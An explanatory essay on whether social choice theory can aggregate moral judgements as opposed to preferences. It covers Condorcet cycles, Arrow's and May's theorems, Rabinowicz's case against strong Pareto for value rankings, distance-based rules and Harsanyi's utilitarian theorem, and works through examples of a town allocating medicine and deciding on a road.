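# Can Social Choice Theory Aggregate Moral Judgements?

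## What is a representative collective choice?

Social choice theory studies procedures that combine several people's votes, rankings, judgements or measures of welfare into one collective decision, ranking or opinion. Two French scholars, the Marquis de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda, worked out much of the mathematics of voting in the 1780s. The American economist Kenneth Arrow gave the field its modern form in 1951, when he asked which conditions any voting method could meet at the same time, instead of examining methods one by one.

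Most social choice theory concerns preferences, such as which candidate, tax rate or public project people favour. Groups often use the same methods to settle questions of right and wrong. Between 2016 and 2018, about a hundred randomly chosen citizens sat in the Irish Citizens' Assembly and considered abortion, among other subjects. A national referendum followed, as Brustle, Fioravanti and colleagues (2025) recount in *The Panel Complexity of Sortition*. A member of such a body may be stating what she thinks is right, which may differ from what she wants. To judge whether the members' combined verdict can represent a people's moral view, we first need to know what makes any collective choice representative.

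### Choosing between two options

Suppose a group votes between two options. A profile lists each person's vote, and an aggregation rule is a function that assigns a collective result to every profile it admits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* defines a rule only by its inputs and outputs, so two procedures that always give the same result for the same profile are the same rule. Majority rule selects the option with more votes and gives a tie when the votes split evenly. A dictatorship is also an aggregation rule, because its output is always the vote of one person chosen in advance.

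Three people voting between two options can produce eight combinations of votes, or profiles. If ties are allowed as results, there are 3⁸, or 6,561, possible rules for assigning a result to each profile. Theorists narrow these down by setting conditions. Anonymity gives everyone's input equal weight, so swapping who holds which view changes nothing. Neutrality treats the options equally, so if every voter switches sides, the result switches too. Positive responsiveness means that when some voters move towards an option and nobody moves away from it, the result cannot turn against that option, and a tie breaks in its favour. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only rule that meets all three conditions on every possible profile. There is therefore a strong case that, with two options, the majority's choice is the group's choice.

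### Three options, and the trouble with majorities

The case weakens when there is a third option. For example, three people might have to agree on how to hand out a scarce medicine. Option A is to treat the sickest first, B is to treat the youngest first, and C is to draw lots.

| Person | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

When the options are compared in pairs, A beats B by two votes to one, because persons 1 and 3 rank A above B. B beats C, because persons 1 and 2 rank B above C. But C beats A, because persons 2 and 3 rank C above A. The majority rankings form a cycle, although each person's own ranking is consistent. Whichever option the group adopts, two of its three members rank the same alternative above it. Condorcet published this result, now called the Condorcet cycle, in 1785.

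How often cycles arise depends on how opinions are distributed. If every ranking were equally likely, cycles would be probable in large electorates, but even small systematic departures from that assumption can make them much rarer. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that cycles cannot arise among an odd number of voters whose rankings are single-peaked. Rankings are single-peaked when the options lie along a line, as tax rates do, and each person likes an option less the further it lies from his or her favourite. Pairwise majorities then form a consistent ranking, with the median voter's favourite at the top. The rankings in the medicine example are not single-peaked, because each of the three options is somebody's worst, whereas nobody with single-peaked preferences ranks the middle option last.

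The Borda count never produces a cycle because it orders options by their total points. Each option earns points for its place in each person's ranking. With three options, first place earns three points, second place two, and third place one. In the medicine example, every option gets six points, so the result is a tie, whereas majority voting produced a cycle.

One drawback of the Borda count is that it violates independence, the condition that the collective verdict on two options depends only on the individual verdicts on those two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) illustrates this with three voters and four options. One voter ranks them A, B, C, D and the other two rank them B, A, C, D. If a first place earns four points, a second place three, and so on, B beats A by 11 points to 10. If the first voter then moves B from second place to last, B drops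 to 9 points and A wins with 10. The collective verdict on A and B has flipped, though nobody has changed their mind about which of the two is better. The count also rewards insincerity, since the first voter can help A by pretending to think badly of B. Borda is said to have replied that his scheme was meant for honest people.

Independence is nevertheless contentious. The political theorist Gerry Mackie points to the American presidential election of 2000. Under independence, the collective ranking of Al Gore against George W. Bush cannot depend on where voters placed Ralph Nader, even though Nader was on the ballot and was hardly irrelevant in the ordinary sense of the word.

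The Pareto condition comes in two forms. Under the weak form, if everyone ranks A above B, the collective must too. Under the strong form, the collective must rank A above B whenever somebody does and nobody ranks B above A. If two people regard A and B as equally good and a third ranks A higher, the strong form requires the collective to rank A higher, but the weak form does not. Critics object even to the weak form, because people can agree on a ranking while holding incompatible beliefs. For example, two men may both favour fighting a duel because each overrates his own chance of winning. Their agreement is then poor evidence that the duel is a good idea.

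### Arrow's theorem

Arrow asked whether any rule could do better than majority voting and the Borda count. His theorem concerns a finite group of two or more people who each rank at least three options. Each ranking is complete (any two options are either ranked or tied) and transitive (if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C). No rule for aggregating such rankings meets all five conditions below. For each condition, the last column gives a rule that fails it but meets the other four.

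| Condition | Requirement | A rule that fails only this |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule gives a result for every logically possible profile | Pairwise majority voting, confined to single-peaked profiles with an odd number of voters |
| Collective ordering | The result is always a complete and transitive ranking | Pairwise majority voting on all profiles |
| Weak Pareto | If everyone ranks one option above another, so does the collective | A ranking fixed in advance, whatever anyone thinks |
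| Independence | The verdict on two options depends only on individual verdicts on those two | The Borda count |
| No dictator | No one person's strict rankings always become the collective's, whatever the others think | Copying one person's ranking |

Any four of the conditions are compatible, but the theorem rules out a procedure that a group could adopt before knowing anyone's views and rely on to meet all five. Such a procedure would have to work for every profile, and even three people ranking three options can produce 2,197 of them, since there are 13 possible rankings when ties are allowed. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) notes that a similar theorem covers rules that only pick winners, so giving up a full ranking does not remove the problem.

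The political scientist William Riker concluded in 1982 that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea, but this is a stronger claim than Arrow's theorem supports. The theorem applies only to choices among three or more options, and only when rankings are the sole input. It does not imply that most profiles cause trouble. If people grade the options instead ("good", "acceptable", "terrible"), a group can order the options by their median grades and meet all of Arrow's conditions, restated for grades. This works only if people mean roughly the same thing by the grades; if their thresholds may differ widely, a closely related impossibility applies. Amartya Sen, who thought rankings gave too little information to judge welfare, showed that numerical measures of each person's welfare help only if they can be compared between people. Maskin (2024), in *A Resolution of the Arrow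 Impossibility Theorem*, argues that Arrow's independence condition is unjustifiably strong, and that a modified version, together with May's conditions and a weak consistency requirement, escapes the impossibility.

Arrow's theorem implies that a group with three or more options has to decide which of his conditions to give up, but it provides no basis for that decision. Arrow described the conditions as "value judgments".

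The theorem also doesn't depend on what the rankings are about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry lists conflicting value rankings among the other kinds of ordering the theorem applies to, and Arrow's own "preferences" already included both private tastes and values about society. Whether the theorem's conditions are reasonable for a given kind of ranking is a separate question.

Independence also allows a rule to consider ethically relevant facts beyond people's rankings, such as their wealth. Suppose Peter is rich, Paul is poor, and Paul favors a transfer from Peter to himself, which Peter opposes. If Peter were poor and Paul rich, Paul would still favor the transfer and Peter would still oppose it. A rule can approve the transfer from rich to poor and reject the one from poor to rich without violating independence, because each involves a different pair of options. Only a stronger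 condition, which requires the same verdict whenever the pattern of rankings is the same, would stop the rule from taking wealth into account.

### Three ways to stand for a group

In her classic 1967 book, Hanna Pitkin defined representing as making present again, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* reports little agreement on any definition. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) found that people use "representative" to mean typical, matching a population's proportions, or standing in for others. The three senses that matter for collective choice are responsiveness, closeness and sampling.

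A result is representative in the sense of responsiveness when it depends on the members' inputs in required ways. Grossi (2021), in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, groups Pareto and positive responsiveness among the "responsiveness axioms" and puts anonymity under equal treatment. Arrow's independence condition restricts which inputs may affect each verdict. All these conditions describe how a rule behaves across many profiles of inputs, so a single result cannot show whether they hold. For example, a dictator's ranking may happen to be the one the majority would have chosen.

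Closeness is a relation between one result and one profile. The mathematician John Kemeny proposed it for rankings in 1959. The distance between two rankings is the number of pairs of options on which they disagree. *Byzantine Preferential Voting* (2018) defines the Kemeny ranking as the one with the smallest total distance from everybody's rankings. In the medicine example, each of the three members' own rankings has a total distance of 4 and the other three possible rankings have 5, so closeness rules out those three but leaves the members' rankings tied.

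Sampling determines whose views go into the rule. When the Norwegian statistician Anders Kiaer proposed representative samples to his colleagues in 1895, as an "approximate miniature" of the population, one critic objected that calculation cannot replace the observation of facts. Random selection eventually became the accepted method. *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (2024) explains that if 48% of a population are women, then on average 48% of a randomly drawn panel will be women. Any single panel may have a higher or lower share.

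Brustle and colleagues treat a panel as representative on some feature when the feature's distribution in the panel is within a small distance ε of its distribution in the population. They measure this distance as the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other. The panel size that makes this likely grows with 1/ε², so halving the tolerated error takes about four times as many people, but it does not depend on the size of the population. They also show that if the panel reaches a decision that is good for its own members, the decision is nearly as good for the population, but this guarantee does not cover a well-drawn panel with a poor decision procedure. Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, models a rule that sees only a random sample of people's views on a random sample of issues. On yes-or-no issues, a large enough sample lets majority voting come close to the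 best available fit with the population. With three or more outcomes per issue, Qiu proves impossibility theorems like Arrow's, so good sampling does not remove that problem.

A town of 700 shows how a choice can be representative in one sense but not another. On the medicine question, 200 residents rank the options A, B, C; 300 rank them B, C, A; and 200 rank them C, A, B. A panel of seven has two, three and two members with these rankings, the same proportions as the town. It adopts the ranking closest to its members' own, which is B, C, A, with 8 disagreements in total against 10 for the next-closest ranking. The result represents the town both by sampling and by closeness.

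If every panel member now moves C to the bottom and changes nothing else, four rank the options A, B, C and three rank them B, A, C. The closest ranking becomes A, B, C. A has moved above B, although no member changed their order of A and B. The panel's rule therefore violates independence, so its result is not responsive in Arrow's full sense. *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons in Social Choice* (2019) reports the same failure for a wider family of closest-ranking rules.

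The reverse can happen too. Suppose the panel were instead seven volunteers who all rank the options A, B, C. Any rule that meets weak Pareto will return their shared ranking. In the town, however, that ranking produces 1,000 disagreements, while B, C, A would produce 800. This is a risk in practice. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) warns that the pool of people from which organisers draw a citizens' panel is unlikely to mirror the population.

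Each sense of "representative" gives a resident a different reason to accept the outcome: her view counted equally, no other ranking would have meant less disagreement overall, or people like her took part in due proportion. These are good reasons when residents are saying what they want. But a resident who ranks the sickest first may be saying what she believes the town owes them, and she could be wrong about that, as could a majority of her neighbours. Which sense still holds when the inputs are moral judgements, and what authority does the result then have?

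## How does a moral judgement differ from a preference?

One resident of the town has a young child who needs the scarce medicine. She wants the town to treat the youngest first (option B), because her child would then get a dose. But she thinks it would be morally better to treat the sickest first (option A). She isn't contradicting herself, because her preference ranking puts B above A, while her value ranking puts A above B. She could write either ranking on a ballot.

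In an argument about voting, the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz relies on the difference between judging an option better and preferring it. People often prefer an option because they judge it better. But someone can judge A better overall and still prefer B, perhaps because B is better for her or because she is irrational. She can also prefer B without a clear view about which is better.

Arrow's theorem covers both value rankings and preference rankings, but Rabinowicz (2016), in *Aggregation of value judgments differs from aggregation of preferences*, argues that groups should combine value rankings differently from preference rankings. He examines a method that picks the collective ranking closest to the individual ones, and thinks it suits value rankings but not preferences. He had worked out the proofs in *Democracy* (2011), which he described as the skeleton of an argument.

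The earlier paper contrasts two simplified pictures of voting. In "popular democracy", such as an election or a referendum, voters report what they want. In "committee democracy", a small group of experts or appointed laypeople give their opinions on the same question. Voters in an election can also be described as making judgements, but then each is answering a different question, whether the proposal is good for him or her. Two residents who want different policies need not disagree about anything, but they normally do disagree if they judge different policies to be morally better.

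Some theorists treat a preference as a kind of judgement, which would remove the distinction. Christian List and Philip Pettit, who helped to found the study of judgement aggregation, read a person's weak preference for A over B as the claim that, from that person's perspective, A is at least as good as B. Rabinowicz objects that if "from her perspective" means "according to her", this replaces the preference with a value judgement. The mother in the town would then be claiming that treating the youngest first is better, which she denies.

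### Interests and judgements

In 1977, Amartya Sen made a related distinction between combining people's interests and combining their judgements. Combining interests starts from how well off each person would be under each option, while combining judgements starts from what each person thinks society should do. According to Gilardone and Baujard (2013), in *Individual judgments and social choice in Sen's idea of justice and democracy*, Sen objected to using one general framework for every social choice exercise and found Arrow's framework inadequate for interests.

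The field's history helps to explain how one framework came to cover both. *The Possibility of Social Choice* (Sen, 1999) contrasts the voting theory of Borda and Condorcet with the work of their contemporary Jeremy Bentham, who added up people's utilities to find the social interest. Bentham's method requires comparing one person's gain with another's loss. In the 1930s Lionel Robbins and other economists persuaded their colleagues that such comparisons had no scientific basis. This left welfare economists with only each person's own ordering of the outcomes, which Sen notes is analytically much like the information in a set of votes.

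Rankings omit how much better one option is than another, which is a serious loss when they represent people's interests. Suppose that treating the youngest first (policy B) would save one patient's life but make another wait a day longer than under policy A. The interest rankings show only that one patient does better under B and the other under A. A resident who judges that the town should choose B may already have weighed the death against the delay, so her value ranking can reflect the difference in size even though it contains no numbers. People with no view at all, such as infants, also have interests.

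A preference need not match either an interest or a judgement. A mother may want a policy that treats her child first, even if it doesn't affect her own health. The economist John Harsanyi used the phrase "ethical preferences" for the rankings people form when they consider everyone impartially, so the word "preference" alone doesn't show which kind of input a theorist means.

Sen's later philosophy complicates the contrast in another way. Gilardone and Baujard reconstruct from it an account of "positional" judgements, which depend on the position of the person making them. Sen's example compares murdering someone with failing to prevent a murder by a third party. A detached observer might count one death in each case, but Sen holds that the person who would do the killing has reason to evaluate the two outcomes differently. This isn't a matter of taste, because somebody else could occupy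 the same position. If Sen is right, being a parent may help shape the mother's moral judgement as well as tempt her away from it. Committee members would then not always be answering quite the same question, even when they all sincerely report what they think is better.

### When most people see a tie

Suppose 100 residents compare the two policies. Ten rank A above B and ninety rank them equal. Nobody ranks B above A, so the strong Pareto condition requires the town to rank A above B.

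If these are preferences, that seems right, because choosing A gives ten people what they want and frustrates nobody. If people are also better off when they get what they want, choosing A increases total welfare. The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld objected to Rabinowicz, in private communication, that a group that prefers A should be willing to give something up to get it, and it is hard to see why this group should make any sacrifice when nearly all its members are indifferent. Rabinowicz answers that the ten give the group a reason to make a sacrifice, but only a correspondingly small one.

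Now suppose the rankings are value judgements. The ninety have considered the question and concluded that neither policy is better. If the town declares A better, it sides with ten people against ninety. Rabinowicz argues that a judgement of equality deserves the same consideration as any other judgement, so the town should declare the policies equally good. He expects any reasonable procedure for combining value rankings to violate strong Pareto.

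The argument doesn't affect weak Pareto, the only form of Pareto that Arrow's theorem needs, so giving up the strong form doesn't avoid the theorem. The argument is a bigger problem for May's case for majority rule. If ballots allow ties and all 100 residents rank the policies equal, his conditions of anonymity and neutrality require a tied result. If ten of them then rank A higher, positive responsiveness requires A to win, just as strong Pareto does. Anyone who accepts Rabinowicz's argument therefore has to reject positive responsiveness for value rankings as well, even with only two options.

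### Choosing the closest ranking

Rabinowicz proposes that aggregation should aim for closeness to the members' rankings, as Kemeny's rule does. He minimises the average distance from those rankings, which picks the same winners as minimising the total distance.

To measure distance when there are ties, we can write each ranking as the set of ordered pairs (A, B) for which it places A at least as high as B. A ranking with A above B contains (A, B) but not (B, A), while a tie contains both. The Kemeny distance between two rankings is the number of ordered pairs that belong to exactly one of the two sets. A strict order of two options is therefore at distance 1 from a tie and 2 from its reverse. For rankings without ties, the distance is twice the number of pairs of options on which they disagree, and the factor of two doesn't change which ranking is closest.

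The town has three possible collective rankings of A and B:

| Collective ranking | Distance from each of the 10 | Distance from each of the 90 | Average distance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A above B | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| A and B equal | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| B above A | 2 | 1 | 1.1 |

The tied ranking is closest by a wide margin. Rabinowicz's Observation 1 generalises the result to every distance measure. Suppose *m* of *n* people rank A above B, and the other *n* − *m*, a majority, rank them equal. Let *k* be the distance between the two rankings. This distance must be the same in both directions, and it must be positive because only identical rankings are at distance zero.

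If the group ranks A above B, it is at distance 0 from *m* people and *k* from the rest, so its average distance is (*n* − *m*)*k*/*n*. If it ranks them equal, the average is *mk*/*n*. The tie has the smaller average exactly when *m* < *n* − *m*, as we assumed. Ranking B above A can't give a smaller average than the tie, given the usual requirement that going from one ranking to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. Squaring the distances, to penalise large ones more heavily, doesn't change the result.

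So any rule that minimises average distance violates strong Pareto. When the inputs are value rankings, Rabinowicz holds that closeness to them matters more than this form of responsiveness in making a result representative.

He traces the difference to a principle he calls Indifference: removing voters who rank all the options equally should leave the collective ranking unchanged, as long as some voters remain. This is reasonable for preferences, since those voters get what they want whatever the group does. For value rankings, it would mean discarding people's judgements because they judged the options equal. Observation 2 is that distance minimisation violates Indifference too. With all 100 residents included, the closest ranking is a tie between A and B. Without the ninety who rank them equally, everyone left ranks A above B, so that ranking is at distance zero and wins.

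Indifference also implies Pareto if one accepts independence and unanimity. Suppose somebody ranks A above B and nobody ranks B above A. Independence lets us ignore all the other options, and indifference lets us remove everyone who ranks A and B equal. The people left all rank A above B, so by unanimity the group must as well. Rabinowicz doesn't put much weight on this proof, because he finds independence highly questionable, but it shows that indifference and Pareto rest on a similar intuition.

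### Does equal consideration require a tie?

Not every reasonable rule will violate Pareto. Suppose the residents score each policy out of ten instead of ranking them. Ninety give A and B the same score, and ten give A two points more. If everyone's scores count equally, A's average is 0.2 points higher. The ninety have their full share of influence, which pulls the difference towards zero. The Borda count also puts A ahead, by 155 points to 145, if tied options split the points for first and second place.

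Distance minimisation gives a tie because it has only three possible results, and none of them is that A is slightly better. A tie is a good result if the ninety mean that the policies are exactly equal in value, since even a slight advantage for A would contradict their judgement. If they mean that the policies are about equal, most of them could accept a collective judgement that A is slightly better. Rabinowicz argues convincingly against ignoring people who see a tie, but less convincingly that the majority's tie must always prevail.

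Adding a third option complicates things further. Let C again be drawing lots, and suppose three residents submit these value rankings:

| Person | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | B |
| 2 | C | A and B tied | – |
| 3 | A and B tied | C | – |

Person 1 judges A higher than B, and the other two judge them equal. Yet the Kemeny rule picks person 1's ranking, which puts A above B, as Pareto requires. This ranking is at distance 0 from person 1's and 3 from each of the others', so its average distance is 2. Every ranking that puts A and B level has an average distance of 7/3.

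The group ranks A above B because of its members' judgements about a third policy, C. A majority ranks A above C, and a majority ranks C above B. A consistent ranking that follows both majorities has to put A above B, even though most people judge them equal. Rabinowicz regards the case as marginal, and it doesn't weaken his proof for two options. But it does mean that distance minimisation can overrule a majority's judgement that two options are equal.

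### Two ways to measure closeness

The Condorcet cycle from the medicine example raises another difficulty. Under the Kemeny rule, the members' own rankings (A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B) are joint winners, and they beat a complete tie, which might seem a natural compromise because it treats all three policies as equally good. The tie is at distance 3 from each member's ranking, while each member's ranking has an average distance of only 8/3 (0 from itself and 4 from each of the other two).

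W. D. Cook and L. M. Seiford proposed a different measure in 1978. They number the places in a ranking from the top and give tied options the average of the places they share. In the ranking A, B, C, the options are numbered 1, 2 and 3, and in a complete tie they are all numbered 2. The Cook-Seiford distance between two rankings is the total number of places the options move from one to the other. From A, B, C to the complete tie, A and C each move one place and B stays where it is, so the distance is 2.

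| Collective ranking | Average Kemeny distance | Average Cook-Seiford distance |
|---|---:|---:|
| Any one member's ranking | 8/3 | 8/3 |
| All three policies tied | 3 | 2 |

On this measure the complete tie wins. The two measures differ on which rankings lie between two others. The first and second members both rank B above C. On Kemeny's measure, a ranking between theirs must also put B above C, and a complete tie ranks them equally. Cook and Seiford's measure considers each option's place separately. The first two members put A first and third, B second and first, and C third and second. Second place lies within each of those ranges, so the complete tie counts as between them.

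Rabinowicz worries that the Kemeny distance does not favour compromises enough. Minimising the average *squared* Kemeny distance still yields the compromise, because squaring penalises outcomes that are far from even one member's ranking. The complete tie then has an average squared distance of 9, compared with 32/3 for each member's ranking.

For moral judgements, however, the compromise isn't obviously an improvement. None of the three members thinks that any two of the policies are equally good. Rabinowicz, in his argument against Pareto, treats "equally good" as a substantive judgement, just like "better". If he is right, a group that declares the policies equal has adopted a judgement that all its members reject. A tie is easier to defend as a way of sharing out disappointment among people with competing wishes. The Kemeny rule at least returns positions that somebody holds, though it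 doesn't determine which of the three the group should take.

Endriss and Grandi study rules that guarantee this outcome for sets of yes-or-no questions. Finding the set of answers closest to everyone's can be computationally intractable, so their rules pick the most representative voter and adopt that person's answers. A group using such a rule always ends up with a combination of views that at least one member finds acceptable. The mathematics of distance doesn't settle whether the group should want that or prefer a compromise nobody proposed.

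### When the group has to pick one

Gustaf Arrhenius, another philosopher, asked Rabinowicz what happens if the group has to name a single best option instead of producing a ranking. In the case of the 100 residents, everyone agrees that A is one of the best policies, but ten deny that B is. If the town can adopt only one, it seems that it should adopt A, even though the inputs are value judgements.

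Rabinowicz accepts the point, but his argument still holds, because a group can consistently judge two policies equally good and still have a reason to adopt one of them. Here the group has a reason to adopt A, because the ninety have no moral objection to A and the ten object morally to B. The point does limit where his argument matters in practice. Many public bodies exist to recommend one policy, and when views on two options follow this pattern, they would make the same recommendation whether the inputs were preferences or judgements.

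The difference still matters when the group publishes its reasons. A panel that recommends A because "A is morally better" misreports the views of 90 of its 100 members. It could accurately say that all of them find A at least as good as B. The difference also matters to anyone who later relies on the ranking. For example, someone might use it to decide whether a town that has already adopted B has made a moral mistake, when the majority's view is that the town has not.

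### "Equally good" and "I can't tell"

Rabinowicz suggests that moral judgements also differ from preferences in whether people can withhold them. A resident who ranks neither A above B nor B above A may have judged them equal, or she may not have reached a judgement. People often withhold judgement when the evidence is inconclusive. It is less clear that they can withhold a preference, which would mean having no attitude towards the choice, rather than being indifferent or keeping their preference to themselves.

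The distinction can reverse the town's result. Suppose the ninety say "I can't tell" instead of "equally good". Rabinowicz extends the Kemeny distance to incomplete rankings by counting differing pairs as before. Someone who withholds judgement on A and B accepts neither (A, B) nor (B, A), so she is at distance 1 from either strict order and distance 2 from a tie. If the town may also withhold judgement, doing so has the smallest average distance, 0.1. If it must give a ranking, A above B is the closest, at 0.9, and the tie is the furthest, at 1.9. A ballot with a single box for "no difference" would not show whether the ninety judged the options equally good or couldn't tell.

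Recent work in economics treats incomplete preferences as an ordinary part of the theory, which gives some reason to doubt Rabinowicz's contrast. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, observe that the usual Pareto condition does not cover agreement among people who have not reached a view. They study a counterpart, Pareto\*, under which society must not consider X at least as good as Y if no individual does.

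In their example, two politicians, Ann and Bob, compare the status quo with a reform. The status quo gives each of them a utility of 0. The reform gives Ann 30 in one state of the world and −70 in another, and Bob the reverse. Both think the probability of the first state is between 0.2 and 0.8. Ann expects to gain 10 from the reform if that probability is 0.8, and Bob expects the same gain if it is 0.2. So neither judges the status quo to be at least as good as the reform, and under Pareto\* society cannot judge it so either. Yet the average of their utilities under the reform is −20 in both states, so a society that weighted them equally would reject the reform whatever the probabilities were.

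Kurata and Nakamura prove that the problem is general. If people's tastes are sufficiently varied, Pareto\* forces society to base its tastes either on one person alone or only on people who share the same precise probabilities. They blame "spurious unanimity", as when Ann and Bob withhold the same verdict for opposite reasons. They propose applying Pareto\* only where people's tastes don't conflict.

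In this model Ann and Bob know exactly how much they value each outcome but have no firm view of how likely the outcomes are. Their preferences have gaps because their judgements about the facts do, so the model gives only limited support to the idea that people can withhold a preference as such. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) comes closer, because it gives each person several utility functions, which leaves the value of the outcomes unsettled. Its main theorem states that Pareto\* holds exactly when, for every way of choosing one utility function from each person, society's set of utility functions includes some weighted sum of those chosen.

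So gaps in preference are at least coherent, and economists can reason about them precisely. Rabinowicz had allowed that they might be possible, but called them much more problematic than abstaining from judgement. The two seem to differ in degree, and his argument about Pareto doesn't depend on the difference.

### Voters who do both

Rabinowicz acknowledges that the division between popular and committee democracy is extremely simplified. Some committee members vote for what suits them, and some voters in a referendum give their opinion on what society should do. Mulligan's *Social Choice or Collective Decision-making* describes a similar division between two frameworks for political disagreement. In the first, no party is right or wrong, and the aim is to treat the parties fairly. In the second, views can be true or false, and moral consideration is owed to the community that will live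 with the decision. The same ballot can include some votes that fit the first framework and others that fit the second.

This matters because the right way to count a vote can depend on what the voter meant by it. Suppose the ten residents who rank A above B are all reporting moral judgements. Of the ninety who mark the policies equal, some judge them equally good and others don't mind which one the town adopts. If we follow Rabinowicz, we should count the judgements and can leave out the people who don't mind. If five of the ninety judge the policies equally good, the count is ten to five and the closest ranking puts A above B. If twenty do, the count is twenty to ten and the closest ranking is a tie, even though the 100 ballots look the same.

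The organisers could ask "Which policy is morally better?" instead of "Which policy do you want?", and provide separate boxes for "equally good", "I can't tell" and "I don't mind". That would help people who want to answer the moral question. It wouldn't stop the mother from ranking B first for her child's sake, and her ballot would look the same as that of a neighbour who believes that the youngest should come first.

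## Does utilitarian aggregation combine moral judgements?

A classical utilitarian wouldn't need to know what the mother meant by her ballot, because he wouldn't count ballots. Like Bentham, he would pick the policy with the larger total welfare, and nobody's opinion of the policies enters that total. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, points out that Bentham gave instructions for calculating the total but never justified adding welfare rather than combining it in some other way.

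Suppose three residents are choosing between building a road (x) and leaving things as they are (y). The road would bring customers to one resident's shop and noise to the other two. All three, including the shopkeeper, judge y fairer, and each thinks fairness settles which option is morally better.

| Option | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Total welfare | People who judge it fairer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
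| x | 3 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Summing interests selects x, but all three residents judge in favour of y. The utilitarian who recommends x thinks all three are mistaken. He isn't misreporting the group's moral view, because he isn't reporting it.

Their judgements could still affect the total indirectly. If living with a decision they considered unfair upset the residents enough to reduce each one's welfare by 0.4 units, the total under x would fall to −0.2 and y would win. But the utilitarian would be counting only the distress, so an equally firm conviction that caused no distress would not affect the total.

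### What rankings leave out

Rankings of interests leave out how much each person gains or loses, as in the medicine example. In the road case, the residents' rankings would be the same if x gave them 1, −3 and −3, for a total of −5.

Sen traced Arrow's impossibility theorem to this lack of information. Arrow had excluded richer information on principle, writing that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that using rankings alone is easier to justify for a voting method than for a planner who wants to know which option is socially better. Sen argued that the planner may need measures of welfare that can be compared between people, or information about what people are able to do and be.

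Adding people's numbers together requires units that are comparable between people. If nothing fixes the size of person 1's unit relative to the others', we could divide all her numbers by three. Option x would then give 1, −1 and −1, and y would have the higher total. Economists have often doubted that any facts could fix the units, but Adler (2016), in *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, finds comparisons between people unproblematic in everyday life. Hardly anyone would deny that a healthy man with a decent job and a loving family is better off than one who is unemployed, poor, depressed and alone.

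Once we can compare gains and losses, it is hard to avoid adding them up. *Preference, Pluralism, and Proportionality* (Chapman 2010) shows that we must do so if we accept four conditions: transitivity, anonymity, the Pareto condition, and a requirement that only gains and losses matter, with equal gains counting equally whoever receives them. Applied to the road, Chapman's method turns the choice into one that the Pareto condition can settle.

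| Step | x | y | Why the verdict stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (3, −1, −1) | (0, 0, 0) | – |
| Add 1 to persons 2 and 3 under both options | (3, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 1) | Everyone's gain or loss is unchanged |
| Swap persons 1 and 3 under y | (3, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | Anonymity |
| Subtract 1 from person 1 under both options | (2, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | Everyone's gain or loss is unchanged |
| Swap persons 1 and 2 under y | (2, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | Anonymity |

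In the last row, x is better for person 1 and no worse for anyone else, so x ranks higher by the Pareto principle. No step could change the ranking, so x must also rank higher in the first row.

Chapman himself distrusts the result. The swaps preserve the total but not each person's gain or loss. Choosing x over y leaves person 3 one unit worse off in the first row and no worse off in the last. The residents could also object to the additions. If they judge y fairer because x leaves two people badly off, they care about how well off people are, not only how much they gain or lose.

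### Harsanyi's theorem

Chapman's proof starts from comparable gains and losses. In 1955 John Harsanyi derived a sum from premises about risk instead. His theorem concerns lotteries, which give each possible outcome a probability, and it has three premises:

1. Each person's ranking of the lotteries obeys expected utility theory.
2. The overall ranking, from morally best to worst, obeys it too.
3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

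Expected utility theory requires a ranking of lotteries to be complete and transitive and to have no sudden jumps. It also requires the order of two lotteries to stay the same when we mix each, in the same proportion, with a third. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone with such a ranking orders lotteries as if each outcome had a numerical value and a higher average value were better. For example, if we set outcome P at 1 and outcome R at 0, and a patient is indifferent between outcome Q for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of P and a 30% chance of R, then Q has a value of 0.7. These values are her von Neumann-Morgenstern (VNM) utilities. Their zero and unit are arbitrary, as on a temperature scale.

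Harsanyi's conclusion is that the overall ranking must order lotteries by the average value of

*W* = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ,

where *u*₁ is person 1's VNM utility, *w*₁ is a positive weight, and so on for all *n* people. The theorem doesn't make the weights equal. Its third premise is a version of strong Pareto for risky prospects, which *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* describes as an expression of ethical individualism, because it makes moral evaluation depend solely on individual evaluations.

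Those individual evaluations are subjective preferences, not moral judgements. Harsanyi separated a person's subjective preferences, which cover whatever she actually wants, from her ethical preferences, which she forms by imagining that she has an equal chance of being anyone in society, with that person's circumstances and tastes. The theorem combines subjective preferences into a single observer's ranking, since by "social" preferences Harsanyi meant those based on a given individual's value judgements about social welfare. So his theorem is about how one resident should get from everybody's interests to her own moral judgement. A neighbour who compares people's welfare differently will use other weights and may reach a different judgement, and the theorem doesn't show how the town should combine the two.

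In the road case, someone with an equal chance of being each resident has an expected welfare of 1/3 under x and 0 under y. If the welfare numbers are also VNM utilities, Harsanyi's observer prefers x. But all three residents judge y morally better, so Harsanyi would have to say that they haven't considered the matter impartially enough.

### Does the theorem support utilitarianism?

Sen accepted the mathematics but said that the theorem "does not yield utilitarianism as such", only linearity. Utilitarians add up welfare, whereas VNM utilities describe how people rank gambles, and the two could differ. For example, a person might be so cautious that her VNM utility is the square root of her welfare.

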